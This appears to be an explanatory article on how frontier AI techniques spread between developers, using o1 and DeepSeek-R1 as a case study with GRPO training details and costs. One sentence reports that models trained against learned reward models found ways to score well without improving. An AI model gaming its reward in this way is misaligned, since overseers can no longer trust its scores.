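# How unreleased frontier AI techniques reach rival developers, and how long a private lead lasts

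## What does a developer hold before release, and what could reach a rival?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known in the West, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. A developer usually has a new model working in-house weeks or months before anyone outside can use it, and may have had the training method for even longer. Its rivals work on the same problems, and they read its announcements, study its products, hire its staff and run their own experiments. Occasionally, someone steals something. How long a developer can stay ahead matters for commerce, politics and safety, but numerical estimates of it often use different definitions of "ahead".

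### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI, divides model development into stages. The developer first collects and cleans an immense quantity of text, images and other data. In the next stage, pretraining, a neural network processes the data, and whenever it makes a mistake the training software slightly changes the strengths of the connections inside it. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that hold what the model has learned by the end of training, and whoever has them can run the model. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so it takes a great deal of compute, the field's word for the amount of calculation used to train, test or run a model. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but still has to be adapted for particular uses.

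Developers do that fitting in post-training. They may show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for some outputs and a penalty for others. Sometimes human preferences decide the reward, but for mathematics and computer code, a program can check whether the answer is right. Developers use such checkable rewards to train reasoning models, which learn to write out long working, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more compute while answering, rather than from size alone.

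Finally, the developer uses the model internally, releases it externally, or both. Most leading firms keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, so customers see only the model's outputs. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. Even customers who see only outputs can use them to train another model. This is called distillation, and it is far cheaper than building a leading system from scratch, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

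### Four things a rival might get

A model's weights are the most immediately useful thing for a rival to take. With a copy, the rival can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study. The copy is only one model and becomes outdated as newer ones appear, though it gives the rival some clues about how the developer built it.

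Technique is know-how. The RAND team calls a piece of it an "algorithmic insight" and defines such insights as the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or some similar quality. The definition covers both ideas and working implementations, in pretraining, post-training and the running of finished models. It excludes weights, raw datasets and compute. It also excludes public knowledge, such as the standard procedure for adjusting weights, unless a firm has built that knowledge into something proprietary.

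A rival that steals a technique can apply it to every model it trains from then on, though the technique alone gives it no model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots follow instructions well. A firm that had obtained it before its inventors published would have improved each later generation of its models, if it had the chips, data and engineers to train them. The same study cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that average, a firm eight months behind the leader in technique, but equal in everything else, would need twice the leader's compute for the same result. At four months behind, it would need about 1.4 times as much.

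Data and tooling are the collections of training material, the programs that filter them and the code that keeps a long training run going. RAND's definition covers only part of this group, since it includes a new method of cleaning data but not a raw dataset. The group deserves separate treatment because a rival can understand an idea perfectly and still have months of engineering to do. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, that developers of open-weight models publish the weights but keep their data mixes secret, though he doubts that the secret matters much.

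The least a rival can learn is that something works. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* cited an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the leading mathematics competition and would stay unreleased for months. Competitors had neither the weights nor the method, but they now knew the goal was achievable, which can help a research director decide where to spend scarce compute. Even a safety disclosure can have this effect. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that details about in-house models could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release.

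### What makes a technique easy or hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that determine how easily an insight leaks (size, access, medium and observability) and two that determine its value to the recipient (transferability and shelf life).

Size is the amount of information someone has to carry away. The transformer, the network design under most of today's leading models, depends on an operation called attention, which lets the model weigh the other words in a passage while it processes one of them. Its core fits on one line: softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the text and d is a measure of their width. The transformer's inventors published this formula, but participants in RAND's expert workshop said that an idea this compact could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training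 pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which no one can memorise, so a thief would need the files.

The RAND team sees no strong correlation between the value of a developer's secrets and their size.

Access means the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. A small group can keep a research idea private for a while, but engineers and infrastructure staff must learn it before the firm can use it in production. Medium is the form the insight takes, which can be source code, a design document, slides for management, or tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. One training recipe often exists in several of these forms, so locking down the code does not stop the recipe from leaking through an engineer who remembers it.

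Observability is how much outsiders can infer about the technique from the product. They can sometimes guess part of a model's architecture from its benchmark scores, outputs and response speed, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace. The RAND study gives the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an easily noticed insight. Users can see such a model at work, but a competitor cannot learn how to train one just by seeing it.

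Transferability is how well a technique carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. A technique that works only on one firm's chips is of little use to a rival. Shelf life depends on how soon a better method replaces the technique and how soon someone else discovers it independently. According to the RAND team, some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others might do so for years. A firm deciding how much to spend on secrecy has to guess how long its advantage will last, usually without knowing what its competitors are already trying.

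### The true lead and what release dates miss

A capability is something a model can do, as shown by its performance on tasks. Three intervals are easy to confuse. The withheld period runs from when a developer has a capability internally to when the developer releases it. The measured lag runs from one developer's release to a rival's release of an equal model. The true lead runs from when one developer has a capability internally to when a rival does.

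Outsiders can observe only the measured lag. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), found in 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That figure compares public models. To get from there to the true lead, write a₁ for the date on which the leader first has a capability in-house and r₁ for the date on which it releases it, with a₂ and r₂ for the rival. Then:

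- leader's withheld period = r₁ − a₁
- rival's withheld period = r₂ − a₂
- measured lag = r₂ − r₁
- true lead = a₂ − a₁

Each in-house date equals the release date minus the withheld period. Putting that into the last line gives a₂ − a₁ = (r₂ − r₁) + (r₁ − a₁) − (r₂ − a₂), or in words:

**true lead = measured lag + leader's withheld period − rival's withheld period**

The four cases below use invented dates. The measured lag is four months in all of them.

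| Case | Leader has it | Leader releases | Rival has it | Rival releases | True lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader waits, rival ships fast | 1 January | 1 August | 1 November | 1 December | 4 + 7 − 1 = 10 |
| Both wait equally | 1 January | 1 March | 1 May | 1 July | 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 |
| Leader ships fast, rival waits | 1 January | 1 February | 1 February | 1 June | 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 |
| Rival was first | 1 January | 1 February | 1 November, year before | 1 June | 4 + 1 − 7 = −2 |

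The gap between release dates equals the true lead only when both firms withhold their models for the same length of time. It understates the lead if the leader withholds its models longer, and overstates it if the rival does. In the last row, the firm that released second had the capability two months before the firm that released first. An observer who knew only that each firm withholds its models for one to seven months could conclude only that the true lead was between minus two and ten months.

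Buck estimates that about seven months passed between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release, and that the gap was longer for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He thinks competition has since pushed developers to release models soon after they finish training and testing, but that this could reverse if one firm pulled clearly ahead. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected public release. Twenty interviews are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the people closest to the work do not take prompt release for granted.

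How long rivals hold back their own models gets less attention, and outsiders know very little about it for Chinese firms. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported an estimate by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that the United States leads China by six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well "have things privately that are really, really good", but he gave no evidence in that remark. Even if he is right, release dates overstate the American lead only if Chinese firms hold their models back for longer than American firms do.

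The length of a private lead depends on which dates are used to measure it. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of pretraining, when OpenAI had only a base model and not the product it later sold. Counting from the end of post-training would give a shorter period. Epoch AI's table gives two dates for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, publication on 20 December 2024 and release on 16 April 2025, so any lag measured from o3 can differ by almost four months. The same table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "unreleased", without a score. A developer may also sell a smaller model distilled from a stronger one that it keeps, as one of the interviewed researchers expected. The release date would then be little help in working out when rivals matched the stronger model.

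A rival that matches a capability may not have the technique behind it. Buck suspects that developers of open-weight models relied substantially on distillation, and concludes that their algorithms are further behind than the gap in capability suggests. The identity holds for both techniques and capabilities, but the two leads can differ in length.

Exclusive access to a capability gives the people inside a developer an advantage over everyone else until the developer releases the model or a rival privately draws level. The advantage therefore lasts for the shorter of the withheld period and the true lead, which is seven months in the table's first row, one month in its third, and zero in its fourth. A developer can withhold a model for as long as it likes, but withholding it beyond the true lead does not extend the advantage. Charnock and colleagues note concerns that in-house deployment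 could concentrate power within a company or let insiders misuse strong systems without outside oversight. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Notes newsletter, argues that public release reduces that concentration by putting frontier capabilities in many hands. A lead of a few months could also come to matter more. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post whose author guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, cites figures from a forecasting model in which the best AI of February 2029 multiplies the speed of software research by 84, while a model three months older multiplies it by 9. Those numbers are speculative, and the author expects them to exaggerate the gap for outsiders, because AI would speed up their work less than it speeds up software research.

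## How did reasoning-model training spread from OpenAI to its rivals?

These definitions can be tried on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, because enough of its dates are public. People at the company were talking about a breakthrough by November 2023. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had published a model of similar strength, including its weights. The table lists the main events and when they happened, in months from o1-preview's release.

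| Date | Event | Months from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Press reports of an OpenAI project called Q* | −10 |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm | −7 |
| July 2024 | Press reports that Q* has become "Strawberry" | −2 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek previews R1-Lite; Moonshot releases k0-math | +2 |
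| December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1; Moonshot releases k1 | +3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1; Moonshot releases k1.5 | +4 |

### From Q* to R1

On 16 November 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit that he had seen his colleagues make a major advance in the past couple of weeks. The board dismissed him the next day and took him back within the week. According to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. One source told Reuters that a model from a project called Q* could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. The problems were only of grade-school difficulty, but the source said the results had made the researchers very optimistic. Reuters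 never saw the letter and could not verify the claims about Q*. Hetzner's *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (2023) repeated the story in Fortune on 23 November, so a rival's staff could learn of it without an inside contact.

An earlier hint may have come in mid-September 2023, when a pseudonymous leaker posted that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence internally. The Decoder suggested that the post may have referred to Q*. Altman repeated the line on Reddit, then edited his comment to say he was playing along with a meme.

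DeepSeek's February 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath* describes a small model for mathematics and introduces an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO scores several answers to the same question against one another and needs far less computing than the usual method. DeepSeek later used it to train R1.

By July the leaks from OpenAI had become more specific. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) described an internal document about Strawberry, the new name for Q*. OpenAI wanted Strawberry to plan ahead, browse the web and carry out research by itself, but the document did not explain how it worked. A source said the project used a special form of post-training and resembled the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 Stanford method in which a model repeatedly creates its own training data. Earlier in the year, two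 people had seen demonstrations of what OpenAI staff called Q*, which answered science and mathematics questions that no commercially available model could answer.

Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's leaders had told staff their systems stood at level 1 on a scale of AI progress and were "on the cusp" of level 2. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* that researchers hoped to put the new AI into a chatbot as soon as that autumn.

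OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, identified o1 as the model that staff had called Strawberry. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included results on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. With one attempt at each problem, o1-preview solved 44.6% and the full o1, which was not yet on sale, solved 74.4%. GPT-4o, the ordinary model OpenAI used for comparison, solved about 10%.

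DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model R1-Lite in November, and outside observers thought it roughly as capable as o1-preview. According to a report on LongPort, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, released k0-math for mathematics in November, k1 for problems with images in December, and k1.5 in January. The report's writer said k1.5 matched the full o1. Several other groups also claimed to have reproduced o1, and one research team showed how far a developer could get just by training on o1's answers.

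Alibaba and Google released reasoning models in November and December 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) reports a score of 79.8% on the same AIME exam, also with one attempt per problem. Each company tested its own model, so the five-point difference from o1 means little. xAI and Anthropic released reasoning models in February 2025.

### How long did OpenAI hold o1 back?

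Buck says that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from the Q* reports of November 2023. That period measures the age of the project, and the model was probably younger. Reuters' source described only one ability in 2023, grade-school mathematics. By September 2024 the leading models did so well on GSM8K, a standard test of grade-school mathematics, that OpenAI no longer considered it useful for telling them apart. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that what it had in November 2023 could do what o1-preview did ten months later.

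In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that years of research went into o1 and that much of it led nowhere. Lightman said he was convinced after the team, following many fixes, trained a model that beat all of the team's specialised systems on mathematics tests. When he read the model's working, he found it noticing that it was stuck, stepping back and trying another way. Neither man dated this result, so it could have caused the excitement of November 2023 or come well into 2024.

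The evidence is better for the last months before release. The demonstrations that Reuters described took place by mid-July 2024 at the latest, two months before the first o1 models came out. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) mentions that Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, had been trying the models for a few weeks before launch. The gap is clearest for the full o1. OpenAI published its scores on 12 September 2024, and Epoch AI dates its release to December, so for three months the capability was public knowledge but nobody outside OpenAI could buy it. Some of this delay was ordinary work, since OpenAI said in September that it was still making the model as easy to use as its existing ones.

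Little is known about how long DeepSeek had its own model in-house before releasing it. The true lead, in whole months, is the measured lag plus the time OpenAI withheld its model, minus the time DeepSeek had its own model before release.

| Models and starting date | Measured lag | OpenAI's withheld period | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and R1, from the publication of o1's scores | 1 | at least 3 | at least 4 − w |
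| o1-preview and R1-Lite, from the July 2024 reports | 2 | at least 2 | at least 4 − w |
| o1-preview and R1-Lite, from the Q* reports | 2 | 10 | 12 − w |

The July row is correct only if the demonstrations showed a model about as good as o1-preview. If OpenAI's leaders were still "on the cusp", they may not have believed they had a model that good.

DeepSeek cannot have had R1 for very long before publishing it. It trained R1 from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024, so it could not have had R1 before it finished pretraining V3. If DeepSeek had R1 a month before publication, OpenAI's lead in this capability was at least three months, and probably longer, because o1 had likely existed for some time when OpenAI published its scores.

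The lead in technique is harder to pin down, but the February 2024 paper gives some evidence. In that paper, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning after a stage of training on worked examples. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, DeepSeek also trained a separate reward model to score the answers. R1-Zero, the experimental model that R1 was developed from, learned to reason without either step. If the February paper described the best method DeepSeek had at the time, DeepSeek arrived at the newer method between February and November 2024. That would put R1-Lite's w between zero and nine months, and OpenAI's lead in technique between three and twelve months.

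That range assumes that Q* already used o1's technique in November 2023. Reuters established that the o1 project had taken over from Q*, but researchers can change a project's method, and Brown's account of failed attempts suggests that they did so at least once. If they developed o1's technique after November 2023, the lead was shorter by the same amount of time.

A long delay before release also makes the leader look faster than it is. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, three months after o1-preview, but the improvement took much longer if a strong form of o1 had existed since the spring.

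### Had leaks already given the method away?

Whether OpenAI could have extended its lead by delaying o1's release depends on why its rivals developed reasoning models when they did. If they learned the technique from the release, each extra month of secrecy would have added roughly a month to the lead. If they were going to find it anyway, waiting would only have delayed OpenAI's sales. And if the leaks of 2023 gave them enough to work from, the secrecy had failed before OpenAI had a product.

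The leaks are the least convincing of these explanations, at least for 2023. Reports about Q* were public that November, but no rival released a reasoning model in the following ten months. The reports gave little more than a name, a claim about school mathematics and a remark about computing power, so outsiders guessed at the method. Many supposed that the name combined Q-learning, an old reinforcement-learning method, with A*, an old search algorithm. Others expected something like the tree search that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to choose moves in the board game Go.

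Brown's account in the Sequoia Capital interview suggests that these guesses were misleading. Tree search suited Go, he said, but did not work for poker, which he had studied earlier. His colleagues had long discussed how to make a language model notice its own errors. Eventually they tried letting it think for longer, as a baseline, and the ability emerged almost by itself. A rival that had believed the speculation might have spent months building a search system it did not need.

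The July 2024 leaks were much more informative. Reuters reported that Strawberry relied on post-training and resembled a published method, STaR. Four people also told Reuters that OpenAI had been hinting privately to developers and others that much better reasoning was close. A capable team that started then would have had four months before R1-Lite appeared, twice as long as a team that waited for o1-preview. Nothing in the public record rules out that DeepSeek or Moonshot began work that early. But STaR had been public for two years without leading any rival to a model like o1, and a source told Reuters that few people even inside OpenAI knew how Strawberry worked.

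Buck writes that OpenAI was at first secretive about reinforcement learning with chain of thought, and that he has heard OpenAI wrongly assumed that the other companies knew about it. He does not say who told him or which companies he means. If the story is true, firms that were well placed to hear gossip about the technique either had not heard it or had not taken it seriously. The story fits a little awkwardly with another of Brown's recollections. When an online puzzle about the number of r's in "strawberry" became popular, the o1 team feared that someone had leaked the code name, and only later decided that it was a coincidence. But OpenAI may have believed that its competitors knew the general idea and still guarded the details.

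Leaks therefore don't easily explain the long silence after November 2023, and they explain its sudden end even less well. Rivals had plenty of rumours in the spring of 2024.

### Were rivals already on the same road?

DeepSeek had published its algorithm, GRPO, seven months before o1-preview, so it clearly did not learn GRPO from OpenAI's release. Reuters reported in July 2024, also before o1-preview, that Google, Meta, Microsoft and most academic AI laboratories were experimenting with ways to improve reasoning. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of long chain-of-thought work, describes several methods for training models to reason that predate o1, including V-STaR and Quiet-STaR, both related to the Stanford method.

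The most important witness is Mark Chen of OpenAI, who said after R1 appeared that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Unlike outsiders, he knew how OpenAI had trained o1 and could compare that with DeepSeek's paper. Crediting a competitor with original work also went against his employer's commercial interest. However, he was in a much better position to judge whether the ideas matched than how DeepSeek had arrived at them. DeepSeek's researchers could have worked out every detail themselves but looked in that direction because of o1. Chen's statement also covers only some of the core ideas.

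During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero developed a behavior that closely resembled one Lightman had found in o1. Guo and colleagues trained the model by rewarding correct answers in the required format, without showing it any human-written reasoning. Partway through, it began to use the word "wait" much more often as it went back over its work. OpenAI never showed users o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek's team had no obvious way to copy the behavior from o1.

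DeepSeek was not entirely independent of OpenAI, though. Guo and colleagues disclose that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly picked up some of those models' knowledge. They say they did not include these answers on purpose. Allegations that DeepSeek deliberately distilled OpenAI's models are a separate dispute.

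Timing is again the problem with parallel research as a full explanation. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others had each worked at their own pace, without regard to OpenAI, some would probably have released a reasoning model before September 2024 and others long after it. Instead, no rival released one in the ten months after the first reports, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both released one two months after o1-preview.

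A shared bottleneck in the quality of base models could produce such a cluster. Guo and colleagues believe that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which developers can bring out with hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute. If base models became good enough for this at several firms during 2024, the same training method would have started to work at all of them at about the same time. This is plausible, and it would help explain why older published methods had not led to an o1. It does less to explain why the cluster followed OpenAI's release so closely, since OpenAI had kept its model back for reasons of its own. R1-Lite also came out before DeepSeek released V3, so V3 cannot have been the base model that made the method work unless DeepSeek was already using it in-house.

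Perhaps rivals already had reasoning models ready, and o1's release merely prompted them to publish. Companies can announce projects in the same month even if they finished them at different times, and R1-Lite was only a preview. R1's base model again limits how much earlier DeepSeek could have had R1. There is no similar limit for R1-Lite and k0-math, which could have been withheld for anything from days to months.

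### Did the release show rivals what to copy?

The remaining explanation is that rivals were slow until September 2024 because they did not know the method was worth the trouble, and that o1-preview showed them it was. The release may have revealed information about the method, or it may have changed what rivals wanted to work on. People who argued about it online at the time often conflated these two parts of the explanation.

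OpenAI announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and that accuracy rose with both more of this training and more time to think. It hid the raw chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons. Customers could then test the model on any problem they liked, which may have taught rivals more than the announcement did. Willison's *o1-mini is the most surprising research result I've seen* reproduces a comment by Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the models. Wei said he could not "spill the secret" but was amazed that a small model could pass 60% on the AIME. This was encouraging news for firms with fewer chips than OpenAI.

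The effect on priorities was probably larger. Before the release, a research director who wanted to move hundreds of chips and a good team to this problem had to justify it with anonymous reports about school mathematics. Afterwards, they could point to an exam on which OpenAI's score had risen from about 10% to 44.6%, and to a stronger model on the way. OpenAI's own people had not been sure that this proof that the method worked would have any effect. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the company had debated whether the public would be disappointed that o1 was not better at everything. He thought the most important result was that performance kept improving with more time to think, and he was surprised at how many people noticed it. Since OpenAI's researchers doubted that outsiders would see the point even after trying the model, it is not surprising that rumours had failed to persuade anyone.

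On the day of the release, Willison predicted that other labs, including those that publish open-weight models, would start to reproduce some of the results.

R1-Lite and k0-math appeared about two months after o1-preview, and the release alone cannot explain that speed. Brown said in the interview that turning a simple idea into a large working system takes a great deal of effort, and Lightman said that many of the hardest problems at OpenAI are engineering problems. It seems unlikely that a team starting from nothing in mid-September could write the training software, collect problems with checkable answers, run the experiments and have a presentable model in November. DeepSeek already had GRPO, and by the time of R1 Junxiao Song, who proposed the algorithm, had also introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. Competitors without that preparation may have gained much less from the same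 announcement.

DeepSeek could respond quickly because of its earlier research, and o1-preview explains why both DeepSeek and Moonshot responded that autumn. The Strawberry leaks may have given some teams a head start of a few weeks. On this reading, OpenAI's secrecy worked for a while, and most of its lead in technique, perhaps ten months out of twelve, came before it released anything. If OpenAI had waited until the spring of 2025, its rivals would probably have been later too, but by less than the full six months, because GRPO and base models would have kept improving in the meantime.

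The date of one finding at DeepSeek could overturn this account. Guo and colleagues credit Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that reinforcement learning on final answers alone makes a model develop long chains of thought, which became the basis for R1-Zero. They do not say when this happened. If it was before OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, DeepSeek found the main idea without OpenAI's help, and the release affected only how much effort DeepSeek put in and when it published. If it was in the weeks after, the two researchers had OpenAI's announcement to guide them.

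## What was the reasoning recipe, and how cheaply was it reproduced?

In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained R1, and that September it published a longer, peer-reviewed account in Nature. The core of the method is reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, and it can be described in a page. How much a rival gains from that description depends on what it already has. Later attempts to copy R1 give a fair idea of which ingredients mattered.

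### Learning from marked answers

The training starts with a model that can already write a plausible solution to a mathematics problem. The developer's software gives the model a question and has it write several answers. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the answers differ, and some may be right. A program then marks the final answers but not the working. In mathematics it compares the final number or formula with the known solution, and in coding it runs the submitted code against tests. The software then changes the model's weights slightly to make the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely, and repeats the process with new questions for thousands of steps.

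GRPO is a rule for how hard to push on each answer. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the one in training, to predict the final mark from an unfinished answer. That is hard to do for a reasoning model, which may contradict the first half of its answer in the second. GRPO does without the second model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

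**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)**

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is that answer's advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones earn 1 each while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) ÷ 8] = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* doesn't specify which kind of standard deviation to use. Dividing by seven instead of eight in the first example gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

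The software then looks for weights that raise the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

**J = group average of [ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KLᵢ ]**

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the model's new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. With ε at 0.2, a correct answer in the example contributes 1.73 when ρ is 1 and 2.08 when ρ is 1.2. At a ρ of 1.5 it would contribute 2.60 without the clip, but the minimum stays at 2.08, so making the answer even likelier on the evidence of one small group adds nothing. The clip doesn't limit the penalty for a wrong answer that has become likelier, which contributes −0.87 at a ρ of 1.5. The last term, with strength β, penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the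 model.

In practice the software does this for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every token in an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the Nature paper, objected to this in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Dead ends and tangents in a correct answer earn as much credit as the steps that solved the problem, so he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that the model has learned a process of reasoning. His objection concerns what the written working means and does not dispute the gain in correct answers.

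A rival did not strictly need GRPO. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a 16-billion-weight model and found PPO considerably worse with its usual settings but almost as good after the team adjusted one of them. *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), an Interconnects newsletter post by a researcher who trains open models, argues that the choice of rewards and data is the key to this kind of training and that many of the smaller details are interchangeable. DeepSeek's experience in February 2024 supports that view. The team ran GRPO on a 7-billion-weight model, limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and raised its score on a standard set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain that still left the model clearly short of o1.

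### From R1-Zero to R1

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied the same algorithm to V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. It replaced the learned reward model of 2024 with rules because it had seen models find ways to score well with learned reward models without improving. One rule rewarded a correct answer, and another rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. At each step V3-Base wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

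The answers could also be far longer than in 2024, at up to 32,768 tokens each. DeepSeek's researchers doubled this limit at step 8,200, and both the scores and the length of the answers jumped. Around the same time, after about step 8,000, the word "wait" became common, and the researchers present its sudden spread as a moment of spontaneous discovery. They did not teach the model to check its work, but the longer limit gave it more room to do so and may explain part of the spread.

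DeepSeek also published its value for ε, which it set to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1. The model could then become eleven times as likely to write a token before the clip took effect, and the lower limit of −9 never applied, because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek found that a small ε cut off learning for many tokens, while a large one risked making training unstable. Without the published settings, a rival who knew the formula would have had to learn this by experiment.

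R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, using R1-Zero mainly as a source of examples.

1. The team took thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a natural conversational style. It then trained V3-Base to imitate them.
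2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable questions, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write solutions to a large set of problems, discarded the wrong ones, and trained on about 600,000 of the rest together with 200,000 examples of ordinary tasks such as writing and translation.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a mixture of checkable questions and general requests, and used learned reward models to judge helpfulness and safety.

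| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Following instructions, IFEval (%) | General requests, Arena-Hard (%) | Programming contests, Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 | 1444 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 1534 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 1687 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 1746 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 2029 |

After all four stages, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero in mathematics and lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The later stages mostly made the model pleasant and reliable enough to release, though they also greatly improved its programming.

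Stage 3 is the most revealing for anyone who wants to copy the result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes it as further training of the stage 2 model, but according to DeepSeek's own list of settings, the team started again from V3-Base. If that list is right, a base model reached 78.1% on the AIME just by imitating 800,000 examples, most of them written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the ability gained through reinforcement learning could then be passed to another model as text.

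DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, using OpenAI's published scores because it had difficulty reaching the model from mainland China. R1 roughly matched o1 on the tasks the recipe trains, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on the AIME and earning a rating of 2029 to o1's 2061 in programming contests. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were new to both models, o1 solved 80% and R1 75%. OpenAI's model was also ahead on GPQA, at 75.7%, and much further ahead on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, by 47.0% to 30.1%.

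### What the $294,000 bought

The peer-reviewed version gave a cost for the first time. R1-Zero took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, and the reinforcement learning for R1 took the same chips about 80 hours.

| Item | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Writing the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

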